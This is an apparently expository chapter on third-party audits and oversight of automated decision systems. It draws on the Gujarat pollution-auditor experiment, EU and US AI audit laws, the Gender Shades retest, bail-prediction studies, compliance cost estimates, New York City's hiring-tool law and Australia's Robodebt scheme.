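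A client or its investors could sue a hired auditor over losses that may far exceed its fee, so Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. They suggest a legal "safe harbor" that would protect auditors and researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. If the protection were too broad, however, an injured person might be unable to recover money from either the developer or the auditor. Without waiting for a new law, companies could promise not to retaliate, as many already do for people who report security flaws.

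### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future income has a reason to be lenient, and may be lenient without taking a bribe or even noticing the bias. Studies of car inspections found that owners avoid testing stations that fail their cars, which rewards the lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

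Accounting has the same problem, which weakens it as a model. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting, and feared losing a very lucrative client. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. There is some evidence that the inspections help, since auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But such a board is exposed to politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped the plan.

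Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also ban fees that depend on the result, but they recognise that auditors could still hope to be hired again. In other industries, a single client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income raises doubts about the firm's independence. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a specialist auditor could hardly keep each client's share below that. Auditors of hiring software have many more possible clients, which makes them less dependent on any one but also gives vendors more auditors to shop among.

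### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. (The same regulator took part in the inspection experiment described earlier.)

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times to measure air and water pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

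Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
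2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

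To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had stayed in it. For one air pollutant, soot and dust, auditors had reported only 7% of those plants above the legal limit. The engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that figure by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5%:

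23.4 ÷ 28.8 = 81% fewer false reports

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, so the worst polluters improved but may still have exceeded it. The 0.21 estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme readings in the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

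Honest reports had this effect partly because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, and it punished the biggest violations most severely. Equally honest audits of automated decisions could achieve less if nobody acts on the findings.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without spot checks, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

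Gujarat made much of the package permanent in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the rules require someone to double-check auditors' work. So the polluter can still pay for an audit, provided it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

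#### Would it work for software?

Some of this should be easy to apply to automated decisions. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records in an afternoon, which costs less than sending engineers back to a factory.

A spot check works best when a question has one right answer, such as how much soot leaves a chimney. Honest auditors can disagree about pymetrics depending on whether they combine the results for its different jobs, and a spot check that repeated either calculation would only confirm its result. An oversight body would have to specify the calculation before it could punish anyone for getting it wrong, and its checks would still miss problems outside the specification.

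Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the most capable AI models, often with narrow specialities. A regulator could more easily assign auditors at random for routine bias audits of hiring tools, because those audits require ordinary statistics and some knowledge of employment law.

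### Which reforms have reached AI audits

Legislators have been much more interested in requiring audits than in changing who chooses and pays the auditor. The main laws so far include almost none of the measures tested in Gujarat.

| Gujarat's reform | Proposals for AI | Laws in force |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses the auditor | Raji and colleagues would let a regulator or accreditation body choose | Companies choose in New York City and under EU platform law; Britain's data protection regulator can reject a company's nominee for a report it has ordered |
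| A common fund pays a fixed fee | Raji and colleagues favour a central fund; Brundage and colleagues list a fund, levies and insurers as options | The company pays in all three cases |
| Random checks of auditors' work | Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor repeat some audits | Neither New York City nor EU platform law requires routine repeats |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Neither paper recommends them | None |

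The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. Its independence rules are among the strictest in any law on software audits. The fee can't depend on the result, the same auditor can't serve for more than ten years in a row, and the auditor can't sell related services to the platform for a year before or after the audit. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system for auditing industrial plants had a stricter limit on repeat audits, and its auditors still filed false reports. They became much more honest only after plants could no longer choose their auditors and someone began checking the auditors' work.

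The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks signatories to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The AI Act's notified bodies, the outside assessors that some biometric systems need, are also hired by the providers whose systems they assess.

American proposals for independent AI audits multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The best-known federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require AI companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill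 a meaningful step but argues that it needs truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Without such records, an auditor has to rely on the company's later account.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A new bill there, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors inside a company can see far more than visitors can, but they may grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, as the factory inspectors seem to have done. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outsiders with less access and more independence.

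These American measures concern the developers of powerful models. They would probably not cover an employer that screens applicants with a small statistical model, so New York City's law remains the main American example of a compulsory outside audit for hiring decisions.

Raji and colleagues' other proposals have made uneven progress. SB 53 created a system through which developers and the public can report incidents, but it covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, not even the break-in at Hugging Face triggered a mandatory report. The EU's AI Act is closer to what Raji and colleagues wanted, because a "serious incident" can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination law. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to the authorities.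 New York City still has no central register of bias audits, and each employer posts a summary on its own website.

### Who accredits the auditors

In Raji and colleagues' comparison, all six American schemes that let a company choose and pay its third-party auditor require the auditor to be accredited. New York City's law, however, lets anyone who meets its definition of independence sign a bias audit, with no accreditation, exam, licence or minimum experience.

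Some accreditation exists elsewhere:

- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Private certifiers check companies against it, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves.
- EU governments designate notified bodies after checking their competence and independence.
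- ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, launched a credential in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold certain audit qualifications.
- The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test advanced models, has published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and says that payment must not depend on the findings. It is voluntary, and following it is not the same as holding accreditation.

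Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller programme, with a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. People without the certificate could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most advanced systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Any such programme would therefore need frequent revision.

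The scope of a certificate matters as much as who issues it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, including whether it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. A vendor could do all of this well and still sell a model that rejects too many Black applicants for a particular job.

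## Two objections to audits: they change little, and they cost too much

Supporters of complaint systems, inspections and hired auditors all assume that outside scrutiny improves automated decisions enough to justify its cost. Two groups of critics disagree. One thinks audits mostly reassure the public and leave systems as they were, as when a vendor earns a certificate for good management and goes on selling a biased model. The other thinks oversight burdens useful software while nobody checks the human decisions it replaces.

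### Reassurance without correction

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote the classic version of the complaint about reassurance in *The Audit Society* (1997). Over the previous fifteen years or so, Britain had extended audits from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power observed that the new auditors seldom examined the work itself. At universities, for example, teaching quality is hard to measure, so auditors checked for procedures to monitor it and records showing that staff followed them.

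An organisation can respond to audits by giving the paperwork to a separate office while everybody else carries on as before. Or it can reorganise its work around what auditors measure, so that teachers, for example, spend time on records instead of on their students. Power disliked both outcomes. He also thought that auditing kept its reputation too easily after it failed. When an audited company collapses, people blame the auditor or the rules and demand stricter audits, as Congress did after Enron, and few ask whether an audit was the right tool.

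Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar criticism to software in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a bad system look trustworthy. They thought new laws encouraged this by requiring audits without specifying who conducts them, what they cover, which standard applies and what happens afterwards. They still wanted audits, but with those details specified. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues agree that external audits need credible standards, and warn that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

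A standard can also make the problem worse by making a poor audit look credible. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. It argues that an audit can plausibly comply with the standard for this software without achieving what the standard's creators intended.

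The EU's yearly audits of very large platforms have strict independence rules, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found that auditors' approaches and results were inconsistent. The audits also lacked methods advanced enough to assess how complex algorithms behave, so a platform could pass without anyone establishing how its algorithm affects users.

### SyRI and the case for stopping a system

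Some critics want to ban certain systems because they think an audit would only help a bad system run more smoothly. In 2019 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale contrasted people who try to make existing systems fairer with a newer group who ask whether anyone should use them at all. The newer group often cites SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare, tax and labour fraud.

SyRI combined files that different public bodies held on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. A secret risk model searched the combined data for signs of fraud and produced "risk reports" on people it flagged as worth investigating. The government could keep a report for two years and share it with the police, and nobody had to tell the person. Officials often aimed the searches at particular neighbourhoods, including two districts of Rotterdam.

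Several rights groups, two authors and a trade union federation took the government to court. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges agreed that fraud was costing the country hundreds of millions of euros and that fighting it could justify some intrusion into private life. They did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But they struck down the SyRI legislation because it made the system "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law did not specify which facts raised a person's risk, and people found out that the system had flagged them only if they asked about the register of risk reports or were investigated. The judges did not decide whether SyRI also broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

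Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI under pressure from the lawsuit. *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, an OpenGlobalRights piece by the head of a New York University project on digital welfare, called the outcome a clear victory for residents of the poor neighbourhoods that SyRI had targeted.

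The ruling is a weaker argument against audits than its reputation suggests, though. The judges objected to the law "in its current form", and one of their main complaints was that outsiders could not verify the system. They might have upheld a more open version. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law that lets public bodies and companies pool data to fight crime, and opponents nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

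The case does show why an accuracy test can't settle everything. Even if an auditor had found that 80% of SyRI's risk reports led investigators to real fraud, the residents of those two Rotterdam districts would still not have known why the government searched their files and not those of people in richer areas. Somebody has to decide whether such a search is acceptable at all, and an auditor has no authority to do so.

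### What companies did after a public audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the objection that audits change little by checking whether companies had ignored an embarrassing one. It repeated *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. *Gender Shades* used portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries, grouped by gender and skin tone. The original researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, in December 2017 and publicly named all three in February 2018.

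In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' latest software. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. These are the shares of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified:

| Company | Named in the original audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
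| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Each named company released a new version of its software within about six months of receiving its audit results, and IBM did so after 66 days. Results for lighter-skinned men were already good and barely changed, so most of the improvement was for people the software had worked poorly for.

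The retest can't prove that the audit caused these improvements. Nobody tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved too, and the three named companies may already have been working on upgrades. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they released their upgrades, and it seems unlikely that all three companies independently chose those months to fix the same fault.

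Outsiders also helped by checking the repairs. IBM tested its new version on its own copy of the audit and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the results in which the software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every face the software detected and found an error rate of 17.0%.

The companies may have fixed little beyond what the auditors had tested. Amazon and Microsoft had both already faced public audits of gender classification when *Saving Face* (2020) found that their gaps between groups were smaller on that task than on other facial analysis tasks. Similarly, if an audit exposed a hiring vendor's low selection rate for Black applicants, the vendor might raise that rate and leave disabled applicants no better off.

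Facial analysis was probably an easy case for audits. Companies could reduce the errors by training on more varied photos, and customers could compare rival products on one simple score. Employers who buy hiring software have less reason to switch products, since they rarely lose money when the software wrongly rejects an applicant.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes audits in other fields that led to changes. Independent researchers and Twitter's staff both found that its software for cropping photos favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most image previews. In the Netherlands, audits found discrimination in an algorithm that helped choose which students to investigate for grant fraud. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people. But the paper offers these as examples of auditing done right, so they don't show how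 often audits work. Twitter disbanded the team that had studied its cropping software soon after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes, including failures, in which people challenged an AI system through complaints, lawsuits, protests or other means. Success was often partial or reversible. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information, or made a small concession and waited for attention to fade. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an organisation promises to change, because it may not follow through. They chose prominent, well-documented disputes, so an audit that gets no press coverage may well achieve less.

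Power's criticism therefore holds for audits that a company can pass with paperwork alone and that nobody follows up. It is too pessimistic about public audits that name the company, measure a specific fault and later measure it again.

### The human decisions that nobody audits

People who think oversight has gone too far complain that critics of software compare it with a perfect decision-maker, when the real alternative is a tired or prejudiced human. Their best-known evidence is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three co-authors, which used court records of several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A bail judge must predict how a defendant will behave if released, above all whether they will return to court. The researchers trained a model to make the same prediction from facts such as the defendant's age, charges and criminal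 history.

The researchers could not count the model's mistakes directly, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But courts had assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Both see similar people, so the researchers could take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk. They could then compare missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

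The judges did badly with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

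In the simulation, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government summary, reports that other crimes could fall by 11.1%. Mullainathan has since argued that criminal justice routinely fails to deliver justice, partly because different judges treat the same kind of defendant very differently. If that is right, delaying a good model also harms people, though nobody can identify them.

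*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews later research that makes the gains look less certain. In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. A model did better than the judges if it replaced them only where they made such mistakes. When it replaced every decision, the result depended on policy preferences, such as how many needless jailings one would accept to prevent a missed court date.

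The simulation also assumed that courts would follow the model. The first randomised trial of a risk score in an American court covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a much simpler tool. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than those in the control group. The score alone would have done worse than the judges, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it.

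In another study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk defendants and 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the minority who did better than the algorithm may have been better at using details it did not have.

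Some tools are better than the humans they advise and others are worse, and courts can't tell which they have without testing. The bail study was itself an outside examination, since researchers checked the judges' decisions against years of official records. It gives regulators a good reason to examine human decisions too, but it doesn't justify exempting software from examination.

### What oversight costs

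Politicians who oppose AI regulation talk more about cost and competition than about bail. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which created the task force against state AI laws, argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to stay ahead of foreign rivals. It says that fifty different sets of state rules are especially hard on start-ups, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The European Commission makes a milder version of the argument, presenting the Digital Omnibus partly as relief for business.

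The order has a point about the burden of fifty sets of rules, but a single national standard would remove that burden just as effectively as having no standard. Its claim about false results does not fit facial analysis, where the companies that narrowed the gaps between groups also cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Hiring is a harder case, because an accurate model might still recommend some groups less often. American disparate-impact law already allows for this by letting employers defend practices that the job requires.

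The most detailed estimates for the EU's AI Act date from 2021, and they remain forecasts because the duties on high-risk systems have not begun. A study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies considered a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated what the provider would spend each year on the Act's requirements:

| Requirement | Yearly cost |
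|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also need to set one up, for €193,000 to €330,000, and spend about €71,400 a year maintaining it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the Act, warned that a small business could therefore face a bill of around €400,000:

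€330,000 + €71,400 = €401,400

CEPS replied that such warnings treated the worst case as normal. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and many companies already do some of what the Act requires. Nearly two-thirds of the €29,277 is for accuracy and human oversight, and a careful vendor would pay for much of that even if no law required it.

The complaint about small companies is more convincing, because a vendor with few customers has to do much of the same work as one with many. For a vendor that screens 100,000 applicants a year, €29,277 comes to 29 cents per applicant. A start-up that screens 1,000 would pay €29 per applicant. An audit rule can therefore protect the largest vendors from competition, even if they complain about the rule.

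In California, the estimated cost of oversight depended heavily on which systems the rules covered. The state's privacy agency calculated that an early draft of its rules on automated decisions would cost businesses about $834 million in the first year. The agency then narrowed the rules, which exempted roughly 90% of the businesses originally covered and cut the estimate to about $143 million. Most of the saving came from overseeing fewer companies, so it is little help in judging whether the state could oversee the same companies more cheaply.

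These estimates cover what companies spend, such as the hours a vendor takes to test its model. They leave out the losses that oversight prevents, such as the wages a wrongly rejected applicant never earns. An earlier audit of the Dutch student-grant algorithm might have saved the government much of its €61 million. Researchers who examined both the costs and benefits of California's workplace inspections found fewer injuries and no detectable loss of jobs. Farley and Lansang (2025) reject the idea that AI audits are just another business cost, and think mandatory audits could hold companies to account without discouraging innovation. They may be right, but nobody can quantify the benefit for hiring without knowing how many wrongful rejections an audit prevents.

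The estimates also leave out the harm that going back to human decisions can do. Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.78, and the employer replaces the tool with recruiters whose own ratio is 0.70. The audit has made things worse for the disadvantaged group, but New York City's law would not reveal this because it requires a bias audit only of the tool. Federal discrimination law covers interviews as well as software, so an investigator with the right records could calculate both ratios.

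## Do people harmed by automated decisions complain?

The case for fire-alarm oversight, in which regulators act on complaints, and the case for liability both depend on how often people complain when software treats them unfairly. If most did, regulators could wait to hear from them, and it would be hard to justify much spending on inspections. But if almost nobody does, a regulator that waits will wrongly take the lack of complaints as a sign of good conduct.

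A complaint about an automated decision gets a result only if four things happen:

1. The person knows that software helped to make the decision.
2. They suspect that it made a mistake or treated them unfairly.
3. They find an office with power over the matter.
4. The office listens, investigates competently and acts.

Uber's drivers completed all four steps, with help from two organisations. Some victims drop out at each step, so even moderate obstacles leave few complaints at the end. If half of those who reached each step got past it, one victim in 16 would get a result.

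### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test because it was meant to help with the first two steps. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions:

- An independent auditor must check the tool every year by calculating selection rates and impact ratios for each sex and each racial or ethnic group.
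- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Candidates who live in the city must get this notice at least 10 business days before the employer uses the tool. They can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from, and the employer must answer within 30 days, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

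The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) handles complaints about missing audits and notices. It sends discrimination complaints to the Commission on Human Rights.

### Knowing that software was involved

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13 (about 3%). Some of the others may have broken the law, but many may have decided that it did not cover them, and an outsider can't tell which. Employers may also send the notice by post or email, so the students could have missed some. Still, most people who looked at these employers' websites would have found nothing about automated screening.

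A lawful notice can also be easy to miss. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets employers post one general notice in the jobs section of their website, without linking it to any position. Someone who applies through a jobs board may never see it. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann says job-seekers are "none the wiser", because they get a rejection, or hear nothing, without learning why.

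### Suspecting a fault

Even if an applicant sees the notice, a later rejection could have an innocent explanation, since hundreds of other people may have applied. The notice might say that the tool measures attention to detail, but the employer doesn't have to reveal the applicant's score or what would have changed it.

The posted audit is meant to help, but it shows how the tool treats whole groups, not whether it wronged a particular person. If the pymetrics software had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as White applicants, about six more of every 100 Black applicants would have got through. Roughly 48 of the 100 were turned down, and nobody can say which six of them the gap affected, so each could reasonably think they probably weren't one of the six.

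New York's auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an applicant may learn little from the posted ratio about the job they wanted. An applicant who reports a missing audit gains nothing personally, because the city keeps the penalty.

### Finding the right office

DCWP takes complaints through its website and 311, the city's general helpline. It asks complainants for details of the job, the notice they received, an explanation of the suspected violation, and the name and type of the tool. Employers don't have to name the tool in the notice, so an applicant may have no way of knowing what it's called.

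The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors made 12 test complaints by calling 311, the city's helpline. Only three calls reached the department, and DLA Piper reports that the helpline misrouted the other nine. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city's records did not list most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

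DCWP received two complaints about such tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site citing the audit. In September 2024, DCWP had told Columbia News Service that it had received none.

Misrouted calls explain only a small part of the low complaint count. If three-quarters of real callers were also misrouted, the two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts, which is still very few for a law that covers hiring across New York City. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate would have to be far worse to change this conclusion. The count excludes anyone who took a discrimination claim to the Commission on Human Rights or a court. But most of the missing complainants probably never called, because they didn't know about the tool or had no reason to suspect it.

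In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law.

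### Workers who know and stay silent

Researchers have studied complaints about pay for much longer than complaints about software. In the 2000s, David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared the complaints that American workers made to the federal Wage and Hour Division with estimates of how often employers broke the law. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, a report for that agency, Weil (2010) gives their result as about 130 overtime violations per complaint, which he calls a conservative estimate. The ratio varied widely between industries.

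Complaints nevertheless led to 76% of the division's investigations in 2008. They did not reliably come from the worst workplaces. Weil found that workers in many of the worst industries were often the most reluctant to complain, because they feared losing their jobs, did not know their rights, or worried about their immigration status. *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 980 workers at 98 large service firms in California, also reports that fear discourages complaints. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that compliance explained a relatively small part of the differences in complaint rates between industries.

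This weakens the argument that complaints show regulators where to look. A regulator that relies on them will spend too little time in industries where workers don't feel safe complaining.

More recently, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) surveyed workers in American shops and restaurants and found that 38% had experienced a violation. Of every 1,000 who had, 265 complained to someone, mostly their own managers, and 14 reported it to a state or federal agency.

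These ratios don't apply directly to automated decisions. Rejected applicants have no job to lose, so they should be less afraid to complain than a waiter who reports the boss. But the waiter can check a payslip against the hours worked, while the applicant has neither a score nor anything to compare it with. In hiring, the lack of evidence seems likely to matter more than the lack of fear, and New York's two complaints are consistent with that guess. People who lose a benefit or get cut off from a platform are in a better position to complain, as Uber's drivers were.

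### Being heard in New York

The comptroller also checked DCWP's reviews of companies that had posted bias audits. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods they used, and whether the company had posted what the law requires.

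The comptroller did not prove these violations, and some companies may account for more than one. All 32 companies had made some visible effort to comply by publishing an audit, and employers that had posted nothing were not in the sample. DCWP had not used its own workbook for investigations or asked the city's technology office for help, so a well-founded complaint could easily have failed even after reaching the department.

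DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had listed. It said it lacked resources and there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department had hardly looked for non-compliance, and the state auditors had found plenty in a small sample.

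#### The change in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and put Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of DCWP. The department stopped waiting for complaints in several areas. In February, DCWP (2026) announced inspections across the city and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, in a campaign against agencies that exploit job-seekers. A settlement with food delivery platforms is more relevant to automated decisions. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), one company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 couriers it had allegedly deactivated wrongfully.

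By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate. However, the cases Gibson Dunn describes from the first months concern fees, subscriptions and wages, so it is too early to say whether hiring software will get the same treatment.

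Inspecting companies suits this law better than waiting for complaints did. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers that a structured review is often the only way to find violations. An official can check in a few minutes whether a company has posted an audit, without having to find a rejected applicant.

### Robodebt

In New York hardly anyone complained. In Australia a great many people did, and the Robodebt scheme still ran for years.

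The scheme's victims knew they had a problem because the government wrote to tell them they owed money, and many knew the figure was wrong. The early letters left out the number of the scheme's own helpline, which made it harder to find the right office. People still complained in large numbers to the welfare agency, members of parliament, journalists and the national ombudsman.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017 and reported in April. The Ombudsman criticised the confusing letters and poor service, and the agency made some improvements. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had when it calculated them, and did not settle whether averaging a year's income was lawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme.

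The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators and kept the 2014 legal advice from them. It also heard that the investigators had let the agency suggest wording for their report and had adopted some of it. The commission recommended a legal duty on the heads of departments to assist the Ombudsman's inquiries. Such a duty would help, but the investigators already had legal powers to demand documents and had relied instead on cooperation from an agency that had a lot to hide.

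Some victims went to a tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and made several similar rulings that year. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn about the rulings, and the agency kept sending letters. The government gave way only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

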